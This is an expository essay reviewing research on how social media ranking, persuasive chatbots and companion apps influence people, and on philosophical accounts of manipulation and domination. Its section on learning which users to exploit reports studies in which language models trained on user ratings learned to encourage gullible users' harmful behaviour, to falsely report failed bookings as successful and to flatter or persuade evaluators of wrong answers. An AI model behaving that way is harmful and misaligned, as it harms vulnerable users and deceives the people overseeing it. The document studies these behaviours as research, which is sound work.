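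In another part of the 2020 project, researchers paid people to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election. Deactivating reduced reported support for Trump, though the effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Gauthier and colleagues point out that this fits their explanation, since deactivating an account removes everything that switching to a chronological feed leaves in place, including the followed accounts.

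The ordinary feed also changed while the experiment was running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes around the election to limit misinformation. Using other Facebook data, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by around 24% in this period. Guess and colleagues had reported that content from such sources was 40.9% less common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. By a rough calculation, undoing a 24% drop would shrink that gap to about 22%.

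That calculation is only a guide, because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and the dates don't match exactly. More broadly, the comparison feed was not the one Facebook normally used. If the emergency changes made the algorithmic feed milder, they may have hidden some of its usual effect on attitudes. Independent researchers have the same problem, because X could have altered its algorithm during the 2023 experiment without telling anybody.

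Even a perfect version of these experiments would miss some influence. Guess and colleagues note that people with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were algorithmic. Milli and colleagues add that ranking can change what people write. If angry posts spread further, politicians and newspapers may produce more of them. Those posts reach both groups in an experiment, and comparing the groups can't reveal an influence that affects both equally.

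### Moving particular posts up and down

Switching a whole algorithm on or off changes hundreds of things at once. Researchers can instead change the position of one kind of post and leave the rest of the feed as it is.

Facebook ran the most notorious experiment of this sort in January 2012. For a week, it withheld some emotionally positive posts from some users' feeds and some negative posts from others', among about 689,000 people. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words in their own posts, by about one word in a thousand. The largest effect in the study was 0.02 standard deviations. Many people were outraged that Facebook had tried to alter users' emotions without asking them, but the measured effect on a person's mood was tiny, and word counts are a crude way to measure mood.

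*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes a more careful version. 1,256 X users agreed to take part and installed a browser extension. Whenever a participant opened the algorithmic feed, a language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to democracy or to political opponents, such as support for partisan violence. Posts with at least four of these signs counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

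After three days with no changes, the extension began re-ranking. For one group it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut the number people saw by 91%. For another it added hostile posts, which raised exposure by 23%. Each group had its own comparison group with an unchanged feed. A week later, participants rated how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees.

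People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate this with roughly three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. But both confidence intervals come close to zero, and the first group's runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. A causal effect is more credible because the two groups moved in opposite directions, as they should if the posts were responsible.

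The participants also answered short surveys inside the feed. With fewer hostile posts, they rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale and their sadness about 4 points lower. More hostile posts had the opposite effect. By the time of the final survey, no significant difference in emotions remained. The warmth towards opponents lasted at least until the day after the experiment, but nobody checked whether it lasted a month.

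When asked whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed anything. So a change in ranking can alter how people feel about their opponents without most of them noticing that their feed has changed. This is useful evidence about covertness for the manipulation test, but it doesn't show that anyone's deliberation went wrong.

Re-ranking affected hostility between parties while X's whole algorithm did not, most likely because the re-ranking targeted the posts that should matter most and removed nearly all of them. Switching between X's two feeds changes many kinds of content by moderate amounts. The re-ranking experiment therefore shows what someone who controls the feed could do, while the experiment comparing X's two feeds is a better guide to what X was doing in 2023.

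A newer experiment on Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, limited the reach of the few users who write most of the toxic posts. People saw less toxic content over two months and liked the platform about as much as before, but their own behaviour changed only modestly, according to Northwestern University (2026). Bluesky's users lean left, so the results may not carry over to other platforms.

### Half a million people without names

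Most of these effects are small for any one person. For a platform's whole population they can still be large. Suppose a ranking change raises the share of users who hold some opinion by one percentage point. On a platform with 50 million users, that is

50,000,000 × 0.01 = 500,000 people.

No one could identify the particular users whose opinions the algorithm changed. In the X experiment, 25.2% of the people who switched to the algorithm considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. If the algorithm moved people in only one direction, most of that 25.2% would have held the opinion anyway. The chance that it had changed any one person's mind would be (25.2 − 19.6) / 25.2, or about 22%. Someone in that group who said X had not influenced her opinion would probably be right.

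The figure of 500,000 is also a net change. If the new ranking moved 3% of users towards the opinion and 2% away from it, the share would again rise by one point, but 2.5 million people would have changed their minds.

A 2-degree rise in average warmth could mean that everyone became 2 degrees warmer, or that a tenth of people became 20 degrees warmer while the rest stayed the same. The average is the same in both cases, although the second would matter much more to the people concerned. Nor does a 2-degree rise mean that 2% of people changed.

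To find out how a feed affects a particular user, researchers could experiment on her alone, for instance by switching her feed every week and recording what she thinks. This works for influences that wear off quickly, such as the anger in the re-ranking experiment, but not for lasting ones, because the effects of the first week carry over into the second. So in the dieting example, even a good experiment might show only that the app's ranking makes women like her keener on dieting, not that it had this effect on her.

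### How far a company can move a population

Computer scientists have a measure for influence at this scale. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define performative power as the largest average change that a firm could cause in a population by any one of the actions open to it. In symbols, with the average taken over all users:

P = the largest value, over all available actions, of the average of |outcome with the action − outcome without it|

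An investigator has to choose the users, the outcome and the actions. For the dieting app, the outcome might be the minutes of dieting video each person watches per day after six weeks, and the actions might be all the share weights the company could set. The vertical bars mean changes in opposite directions don't cancel out. If a new weight changed four viewers' daily minutes by +10, +2, 0 and −4, the ordinary average change would be 2 minutes, but the average used for performative power, which ignores the signs, would be 4 minutes.

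No experiment can measure this exactly, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the change. But any experiment on a real platform gives a minimum. Opposite changes cancel out in an ordinary average, so it can't be larger than the average that ignores direction, and the company might have had stronger actions available. For users who start on X's chronological feed, the estimate of 5.5 points implies that switching them to the algorithm would change at least 5.5% of their answers about the Trump investigations, with the same wide margin of error.

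Hardt and colleagues use an earlier study to calculate a minimum value of the measure for search advertising. Moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first brought 48 extra clicks per 10,000 searches. Advertisements in the second slot got about 233, so the change in position alone raised clicks by 21%. To do this calculation, an investigator needs to know the effect of something the firm can do, but not the firm's objective or market share. *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains that the measure can be used both for effects a platform could cause and for the effect of something it has already done.

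Performative power also limits how much a firm can gain by steering its users. Hardt and colleagues prove that steering people towards predictable behaviour, instead of only learning from existing data, can cut a firm's prediction error by at most an extra 4 × L × P, where P is the firm's performative power and L is how sharply its prediction error responds to changes in the data. If P is close to zero, a system with a control incentive has almost nothing to gain from changing its users.

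In their theoretical model, personalising decisions increases a firm's power, while competition and good outside options reduce it. Two firms that offer perfect substitutes can end up with no power, but social media apps are rarely perfect substitutes.

Hardt and colleagues suggest using performative power to flag markets that deserve a closer look. They say that a finding of harm needs further argument, even when a firm's performative power is high.

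### What the experiments say about modulation

The six features of modulation describe how a feed works, and these experiments support some of them much better than others.

| Feature | What the experiments support |
|---|---|
| Acts on surroundings | Well supported. Moving posts up or down was enough to change how people felt about their opponents |
| Probabilistic | Well supported. Some answers became a few points more common, and most people's probably stayed the same |
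| Outside rules | True of both feeds on X and of the re-ranking, but nobody tested whether it made a difference |
| Individual | Partly supported. Democrats and Republicans saw very different posts, but nobody compared a personal feed with one that was the same for everyone |
| Fed by behaviour | Partly supported, through the accounts people followed. Nobody isolated the effect of pauses and watch time |
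| Continuous | Untested as a cause. The algorithm ran throughout, but nobody compared it with one that had stopped adjusting |

The evidence on following comes closest to showing a feedback loop. The algorithm showed people new accounts, and they followed some of them, which changed what appeared even in their chronological feeds. But following an account is a deliberate act with a predictable result. The loop in the dieting example depends on the woman's pauses, which she may not know the app is recording.

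Personal adjustment may even have had nothing to do with the shift in X users' opinions. The algorithm favoured conservative posts for Democrats and Republicans alike, so a feed that showed every user the same conservative posts might have had the same effect. Such a feed would not count as modulation.

Testing whether a feed changes people by continuing to adjust to them would take a third group, in addition to one with the ordinary feed and one with a chronological feed. The third group would get an algorithmic feed whose ranking stopped learning from each person on the first day. If people on the ordinary feed changed more than people in the third group, the continued adjustment would be the cause. Outside researchers would struggle to run this test because a browser extension can reorder the posts X sends but can't stop X's own model from learning.

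## Judging personalised persuasion

Personalised persuasion is easier to test than a feed because researchers can build a persuasive chatbot themselves, choose its instructions and randomly assign people to talk to it. The results are easy to misread, though, because "personalised" can mean three different things.

### Three meanings of "personalised"

An advertiser can personalise by choosing whom to address. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (Zard, 2024) distinguishes contextual, segmented and behavioural advertising. Contextual advertising depends on the page someone is reading, the time of day or the weather, so it isn't personalised. Segmented advertising uses broad facts that people have disclosed, such as their age and country, and behavioural advertising uses what companies have observed them doing. For example, the American retailer Target worked out from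 customers' shopping which of them were probably pregnant. It then posted them booklets about nappies, which could have been the same for every recipient.

An advertiser can also fit the message to the person, for instance by telling a tired parent that a diet plan gives people energy and a retired man that it lowers blood pressure. Finally, a chatbot can change its approach after each reply in a conversation.

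| Meaning | Question for the manipulation test | Question for the modulation test |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to address | Did the operator pick these people, or this moment, because they would be easier to mislead or pressure? | Does what they do next change who gets the next message? |
| Fitting the message | Does the message distort or leave out something this person would want to weigh? | Usually none, because a single fitted message doesn't keep adjusting |
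| Adapting within a conversation | Do the replies answer her reasons, or just try whatever works on her? | Does the adjustment continue, under rules she doesn't control? |

Choosing the audience can be manipulative even if the message is true and the same for everyone, as when an advertiser times a message to reach teenagers who feel useless. It can also make advertising look more persuasive than it is. Zard reports that Google's behavioural advertising got a better response than its other kinds. But suppose 2% of people chosen at random would buy a diet plan this week anyway, compared with 10% of those who have just searched for one. An advertisement that changes nobody's mind will look five times as successful with the second group.

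### How much personal data adds

Microtargeting combines the first two meanings by choosing a narrow audience and fitting a message to it. Much of the alarm about it goes back to the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's well-publicised claims about the American election and British referendum of 2016.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested whether tailoring a message to its reader makes it more persuasive. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 argue against the views of 1,862 Americans on immigration and 1,819 on politics in schools. Some participants read a generic message, and others read one based on their own answers at the start of the survey. Two more groups had a six-turn conversation with the model. It argued directly with one group. With the other, it used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that draws out people's own reasons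 for changing.

In most groups, opinions moved by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Neither the tailored message nor the conversations did better than the generic message. The experiments could have missed a difference of about one point, but probably not one as large as theories of tailoring predict.

A much larger study did find a small gain from personal data. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

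The researchers personalised the model's replies by putting the person's opinion and her explanation of it into the model's instructions, by training models on conversations that included such details, or by using the details to select the most promising reply. The table compares the average gain from personalisation with the gains from other changes.

| Change | Effect before the change (points) | Gain (points) |
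|---|---|---|
| Using personal data | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| Training a model with ten times the computing power | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Selecting replies with a second model that predicts what will persuade (open models only) | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Replacing the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with the March 2025 version | 8.6 | 3.5 |

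The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size. They differed in post-training, the training a developer gives a model after it has learned to predict text. A company that wants a more persuasive chatbot would therefore gain more from changing its training or instructions than from collecting more data about its users. This applies to the data tested here, which were mostly opinions and demographics. A record of everything someone has told a chatbot over two years might be more useful.

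The two studies' results on conversation conflict. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Their conversations could last up to ten turns and contained far more text than the message, so the advantage may not come from adapting to the person.

### Facts, and whether they are true

In the same experiments, the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce the largest number of checkable claims. Each extra claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the claims also became less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

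If someone combined all the most persuasive settings, the estimated effect would be 15.9 points, with 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. So the number of inaccurate claims would rise from about one per conversation to nearly seven.

Newer models don't all become more persuasive when told to use facts. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people, using arguments about the American minimum wage and university fees for illegal immigrants. They compared the share of people who ended up on the chatbot's side with the share in a comparison group. Telling Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to use information raised the difference slightly, from 17 to 20 percentage points, but the same instruction cut GPT-5's effect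 from 20 points to 11.

Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Conversations in which the chatbot suggested an action, such as calling a state representative, were more persuasive, but a chatbot may make such suggestions mainly to people who are already starting to agree.

Chen and colleagues also found that chatbots persuaded more people than real campaign advertisements did. On immigration, the average chatbot persuaded 20% of people and a campaign video persuaded 13.5%. The video lasted at most a minute and a typical conversation had seven turns, so the study compared the two formats without equalising the amount of persuasion in each.

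### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Comparing a chatbot with people in the same format is fairer. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included canvassers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to research them and could win up to £1,000.

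On a 100-point scale, the AI still moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, 5.9 points further than the canvassers and 4.6 points further than the debaters. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. This didn't significantly improve their results.

The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead and only tied with the coached debaters. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

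The researchers attribute the AI's advantage to the amount of information it provides, and human persuaders who made more claims also did better. However, they limited length and speed together, so people may have found the extra claims convincing or may have had too little time to think of objections. The difference matters for the manipulation test because giving someone more reasons is persuasion, while overwhelming her ability to weigh them is much closer to manipulation. An experiment that delivered the same long messages slowly could help separate the two explanations.

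AI also had an advantage in raising money. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a conversation on another subject, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the change in opinion faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

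### Eight weeks of hidden argument

People in these experiments talked about the chosen subject because researchers had arranged it. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for an opening, roughly as a patient version of the Grok instruction would have done. They built an assistant much like ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks to get used to it. In August 2026 the researchers assigned 3,160 of them at random to three groups:

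- 1,422 people got an assistant with secret instructions to argue against their own view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no conditions.
- 1,106 people got the ordinary assistant.
- 632 people got the ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI during the final survey.

The secret instructions told the assistant to mention UBI only when a conversation already touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation, and at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two. All three groups earned money for holding at least ten conversations a week.

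The researchers chose UBI to give hidden persuasion a good chance of working. Many Americans have no firm view on it, and politicians in both parties have backed similar ideas. UBI is also easy to bring up, because everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5% of conversations, while abortion made up 0.04%. AI companies also have a plausible motive to promote it, as an answer to job losses caused by AI.

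| | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Movement towards the side argued | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Change in support for paying every adult $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Median length of the sentences naming UBI | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

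The interval for hidden argument starts just below zero, but the result counts as statistically significant because the researchers had registered in advance a one-sided test, which checks only for movement towards the side argued. The upper end of the interval, 0.07 standard deviations, is more informative. It is only about a fifth of the effect of one open conversation, so the experiment rules out a large effect from this kind of hidden argument.

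This is partly because many people never heard the argument. After five weeks, UBI had come up for only a third of the group. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, which raised the figure to 60% by the end.

Low exposure doesn't explain everything, though. Being in the hidden-argument group raised the share of people who heard the assigned side at least once by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those people, the effect on them was about

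0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations,

which is still far below 0.36. Nor did repetition seem to help. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings heard the argument 2.4 times as often as those with the fewest, but they weren't persuaded any more.

The tenfold difference in persuasion can't be attributed to openness alone, because the open conversation was also longer, stayed on one subject and ended just before the final questions. Earlier in the study, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which was told either to present it favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. So slanted instructions can shift opinions when people spend a whole conversation on the subject.

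People who got the hidden argument were also slightly more inclined to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and slightly less willing to go on using it (by 0.11). They had all agreed to a study in which they might meet persuasive information, so they may have been more alert to persuasion than ordinary users. On the other hand, a company could do more than these researchers did, for instance by training its model to persuade or steering it towards biased sources.

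The experiment covers only one kind of gradual influence. The assistant waited for suitable topics, but a more fully modulated version would also learn which arguments worked on which person. The assistant didn't rank anything either, so the result doesn't contradict the evidence from X, where political posts appear whether or not anyone brings up politics. The experiment also provides little evidence about emotional dependence, because someone who has used an assistant for a few weeks to plan trips and check facts is in a very different position from someone who treats a chatbot as her closest friend.

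### False claims and hidden sponsors

None of these effects is large enough, or small enough, to settle whether a chatbot manipulates people. That depends on how it persuades them.

False claims are the most obvious way to get someone to make a mistake, but a chatbot tuned to persuade may produce them as a side effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but didn't become significantly more persuasive. In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. People could also barely tell when they were hearing falsehoods. The correlation between the share of claims that were false and people's sense that the other side had lied was 0.05.

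Rewarding a system only for persuasion therefore does little to favour true claims over false ones. This is a problem for the intention-free account of manipulation, because if the falsehoods are just by-products, their bad effect on people's choices may not help explain why they occur. But if a company knows that 30% of its chatbot's claims are false and doesn't change the settings, it can't plausibly call further false claims accidental.

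Hidden sponsors are a problem even when every claim is true. Someone who asks a general-purpose assistant how to lose weight will probably assume that no diet company has paid for the answer. If one has, she is wrong about the kind of influence she is under, which is what the hiddenness test is used to detect.

Sponsors have a reason to stay hidden. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge descriptions of political campaigning. People found a campaign less acceptable, and more threatening to their autonomy, if it aimed to persuade them rather than just inform them. They also objected more to a chatbot than to a human campaigner. But people can disapprove of a campaign and still be persuaded by it, and the participants were judging descriptions, not real conversations. The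 one open conversation about UBI worked very well even though people could tell it was trying to persuade them.

Labelling messages as AI-generated hasn't reduced their persuasive effect in earlier research, according to Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 paper. A label that reads only "AI" also leaves out who is paying and what they want, which a user would need to know to judge the advice.

### Companion apps that discourage goodbyes

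Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six of these apps respond when someone tries to leave. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and said goodbye. The abstract calls these "real farewells", although the users were simulated and only the apps' replies were real.

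On five of the apps, 37% of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user talking. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, never used such a tactic.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies.

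| Jessie's reply | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| A hint that she has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
| Grabbing the user's arm and refusing to let go, in words | 63 | 1.6 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 |
| Saying that she exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 |

Curiosity and anger helped explain why people kept writing, but enjoyment did not. In a sample of 250 people who had sent at least one more message, 75% repeated that they wanted to go, and many were being polite.

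De Freitas and colleagues call the arm-grabbing tactic "physical or coercive restraint", but it isn't coercion in the sense used here, because Jessie couldn't hold anyone and users could end the conversation with an on-screen button. These tactics mostly work by open pressure, so a test for hidden influence alone would miss them. The Mistake Account fits better, at least for people who stayed although they thought they should leave. Hinting at one more thing to say is harmless unless there is nothing more to say, in which case it is a trick.

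The audit doesn't show that any company wrote these replies on purpose. They could also come from the fiction that language models learn from, in which lovers beg each other to stay, or from users, who create many of the characters on some of these apps. Flourish's results suggest that a company can avoid the problem. An investigator could ask whether the other companies measured how such replies affected session length, and what they did with the results.

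The tactics may also backfire, since in a later experiment they made people more inclined to leave the app for good, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or controlling. But we can learn little from an extra minute with an unfamiliar chatbot about people who have confided in the same companion for months. Guilt, for example, had no detectable effect on conversations with Jessie but might matter far more in a long relationship.

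### Learning which users to exploit

A chatbot can also learn to exploit vulnerable people without anyone designing it to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users, much as a company might train on real users' thumbs up and thumbs down. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as taking drugs. The researchers made some users gullible, so that they rewarded encouragement to give in, while the rest rewarded sensible advice.

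Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to recognise them from information about their character and past. It encouraged their harmful behaviour and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The earlier examples of control incentives mostly involved systems that plan far ahead, but these models optimised for approval only one or two replies ahead.

Such behaviour is hard to catch. Suppose a chatbot always misbehaves with 2% of its users and never with the others. An auditor who reads 50 conversations at random has a 36% chance of finding nothing wrong (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). She would have to read about 150 to reduce that chance to 5%. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't help either, because the model that had learned to target 2% of users scored the same on them as before training.

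The obvious fixes worked only partly. Adding examples of safe behaviour did little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another model filter out harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in a setting where the chatbot booked tickets, the filter kept it from learning to tell users that failed bookings had gone through, and it learned to talk them out of booking at all instead.

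Targeting the gullible users is manipulation on almost any account. The model exploits a weakness they don't know it has detected, and it does so because the tactic works on people like them. The main doubt is whether this happens outside a simulation, since the researchers built the gullible users to be exploitable and used fairly small models from 2024.

Evidence from real people is more limited. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which training on human feedback led models to convince evaluators that wrong answers were right. *Position* (2026), which argues for designing language models around users' well-being, notes that OpenAI has withdrawn updates that made its models too flattering. It also cites reports of assistants that kept affirming users' delusions even when the users said they were frightened or unsure.

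The withdrawn updates don't show that a model in public use has learned to single out vulnerable people, but a chatbot can harm them without targeting them. A chatbot that agrees with everyone will give most people a little unearned praise, but it will also confirm the fears of someone who believes that her neighbours are spying on her.

### Testing a chatbot that sells diet plans

Williams and colleagues compared how their trained model answered two users who differed only in how gullible they were. An investigator could do the same with a chatbot that sells diet plans. She would write the same messages for two customers, except for one sentence in which one customer mentions that she is recovering from an eating disorder. She would then run each conversation many times, because the replies vary.

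If the chatbot presses the recovering customer harder, or omits a warning it gives the other customer, it is exploiting her vulnerability. If it treats them alike, it may still be doing something wrong, since a decent salesperson would have stopped selling once she mentioned the disorder. The investigator should also check the chatbot's claims and whether customers know who is paying for its advice.

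A clean result from this test would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the chatbot may have learned to respond to a sign of vulnerability that the investigator didn't think to include, such as messages sent at three in the morning. The company could look for such signs in the conversations it used for training, which outsiders usually can't see.

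## Deciding whether the influence is wrong, and who answers for it

Establishing that a practice is coercive, manipulative or modulating does not settle whether it is wrong. A platform can justifiably threaten to close the account of someone who sells fake knives. Friends who manipulate you into staying sober may be helping you, and good teachers modulate their pupils. Coercion and manipulation usually need a justification, while modulation needs one only if something else about it is wrong.

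### Acting for one's own reasons

Graff (2025) argues in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* that critics of social media should stop trying to prove manipulation. Most accounts of manipulation require an intention, and he doubts that anyone can find one. Philosophers dispute whether a company can intend something beyond what its staff intend, and companies control their public statements too carefully for those statements to settle what they intended. The staff may not have foreseen the effect. The claim that the algorithm intended it is even more controversial.

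Pepp and colleagues avoid this problem by not requiring intention, and Graff thinks they are on the right track. But their test requires an explanation of why the system behaved as it did, which is often impossible to give for a large neural network.

He proposes instead that influence is wrong if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained, unless something outweighs the wrong. This makes wrongful influence a kind of negligence. If a housing company neglects a building and it collapses on the tenants, the company is in the wrong whatever it intended. Someone who exposes people to asbestos wrongs them even if nobody can prove whose cancer it caused. Feeds resemble the asbestos case because experiments can rarely identify the users whose minds a feed changed.

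Graff sets two conditions for personal autonomy:

1. The person can, often enough, recognise good reasons and act on them.
2. Her decisions fit, often enough, with her broader commitments, projects and life plans.

A person can meet each of the two conditions to a greater or lesser degree. An influence can weaken the abilities she needs to meet a condition, or put her in circumstances where even a capable person would probably fail to meet it. Because an influence can affect either condition in either way, there are four kinds of damage, which the table applies to the dieting feed.

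| | Acting for good reasons | Keeping to her own projects |
|---|---|---|
| Weakens her abilities | Weeks of bad advice leave her less able to tell sound claims from nonsense | Constant comparison lowers her self-esteem, and she stops trusting her own plans |
| Creates bad circumstances | A video falsely claims that a juice cleans the liver, and she believes it | After a bad day, accurate advice on losing weight tempts her away from her recovery plan |

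The bottom right cell is the least obvious. In Graff's example, Alice has decided to spend her free evenings learning French. An app shows her photographs of friends at parties and then, when she feels insecure, an advertisement for concert tickets, which she buys. She has a real reason to go, since she may enjoy the concert, and one lost evening hardly matters. But if the app does this most evenings, she never learns French, and how she spends her time no longer reflects anything she decided. Graff thinks the problem remains even if the app only detected her insecurity and didn't cause it.

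The three versions of the woman in the dieting example call for different judgments. If she is trying to lose weight and the advice is sound, 40 videos a day may help her. If she is recovering from an eating disorder, even accurate videos work against a commitment she has made. If the videos appal her and she can't look away, she is barely acting for a reason.

The company's records don't let it tell these women apart. Graff argues that this doesn't excuse the company, because it can predict this sort of damage without knowing anybody's plans. Suppose 10,000 viewers linger on dieting videos as she does, and 300 of them are in recovery. The company can know that the ranking will be bad for some viewers without knowing which 300 are in recovery.

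It is hard to decide how much risk is too much. Even bookshops and friends with spare concert tickets put people's plans at some risk. Graff requires a high probability of leaving people substantially less autonomous than they would otherwise be, and he offers warning signs rather than a sharp line. He also says his examples are mostly illustrative and findings on social media and self-esteem are inconclusive. Doctors know roughly how much asbestos exposure raises the risk of cancer, but nobody has a comparable figure for dieting videos. To get one, researchers could ask people how they intend to spend their evenings, assign them different feeds, and check a month later who followed through.

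### Small wrongs and large powers

*What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (Benn and Lazar, 2022) distinguishes "interactional" objections, which concern what a company does to an individual, from "structural" ones, which concern the distribution of power, knowledge and wealth that results from millions of such interactions. Benn and Lazar think the structural objections are stronger.

One person's data are worth almost nothing, which weakens the complaint that platforms exploit people by trading free services for valuable data. Benn and Lazar compare users to millions of people who each sell a piece of a jigsaw, with many duplicates, to a collector who spends a fortune putting it together. No single seller is cheated of much, unlike the owner of a masterpiece who sells it cheaply to a collector who knows its worth. But together users supply something enormously valuable, and a few companies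 decide how to use it and what anyone else may learn from it.

They treat manipulation similarly. They consider it more serious when it was more likely to succeed and when it led to a worse choice, and they think most targeted advertising scores low on both. But an influence with a small chance of changing any one person's choice can still shift a population by a few points, which may be enough to decide an election. They call this stochastic manipulation, and they are most troubled by how much power it gives a few people over everyone else.

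Stochastic manipulation can do damage even when it fails. Benn and Lazar compare this to suspecting that some of your fellow citizens are remote-controlled robots. You would have little reason to debate your fellow citizens in good faith, even if none of them were robots.

This is a good account of the political effects measured on X. It fits the dieting example less well, because the average chance of harm can be low even when some people's chance is high. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained behaved well with 98% of its users but encouraged the gullible 2% to harm themselves. Those users would have had a serious complaint of their own, and the woman in recovery has one too. Benn and Lazar accept something similar about people whose feed has badly distorted their picture of the world.

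Benn and Lazar conclude that the central problem is legitimacy, meaning whether anyone has the right to hold this power. Companies acquired it through private transactions, so their only claim to it is their users' consent, which Benn and Lazar think does little to justify power over a whole society. Cohen has a related fear, that citizens will lose the ability to form their own aims. Benn and Lazar offer no solution. Making feeds better for public debate would require someone to decide what people ought to see. Leaving that decision to the companies would increase their power, and Benn and Lazar think giving governments the same access to people's digital lives would be worse.

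### Power that nobody uses

Republicans, in the philosophical sense, hold that a person is unfree if someone else has unchecked power over her, even if they never use it. Their standard example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. According to the philosopher Philip Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in choices the other is in a position to make.

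In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) applies this to feeds and advertising. He describes a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window, in case ring advertisements appear on other devices and spoil the surprise. The man has changed his behaviour to suit a system he can't control, even though nobody has stopped him from doing anything.

Interference can also be harmless on this view. Pettit's example is an alcoholic who is grateful to someone for locking up the drink. If the woman in recovery asks the app to block dieting videos, and can change her mind later, the app is limiting what she sees, but on terms she has set.

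*Digital Domination* (Aytac 2022), an earlier article with the same main title, argues that platforms dominate people specifically as citizens. People need the large platforms to organise and protest, and the companies decide which posts stay up and who sees them. In 2020, for example, Twitter suspended the account of Lawyers for Civil Rights, a Boston non-profit, after it posted support for Black Lives Matter. Aytac thinks citizens' lack of control over this power makes it objectionable even when the company makes the right decision.

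By this standard the dieting app dominates its users even in weeks when it treats them well, because the company could change the share weight tomorrow. Hardt and colleagues' measure of performative power also concerns what a firm could do, since it measures the largest effect the firm could cause. But domination is a complaint about who controls the company, and the company has the same power when it shows cooking videos, so domination can't explain what is wrong with the dieting videos in particular.

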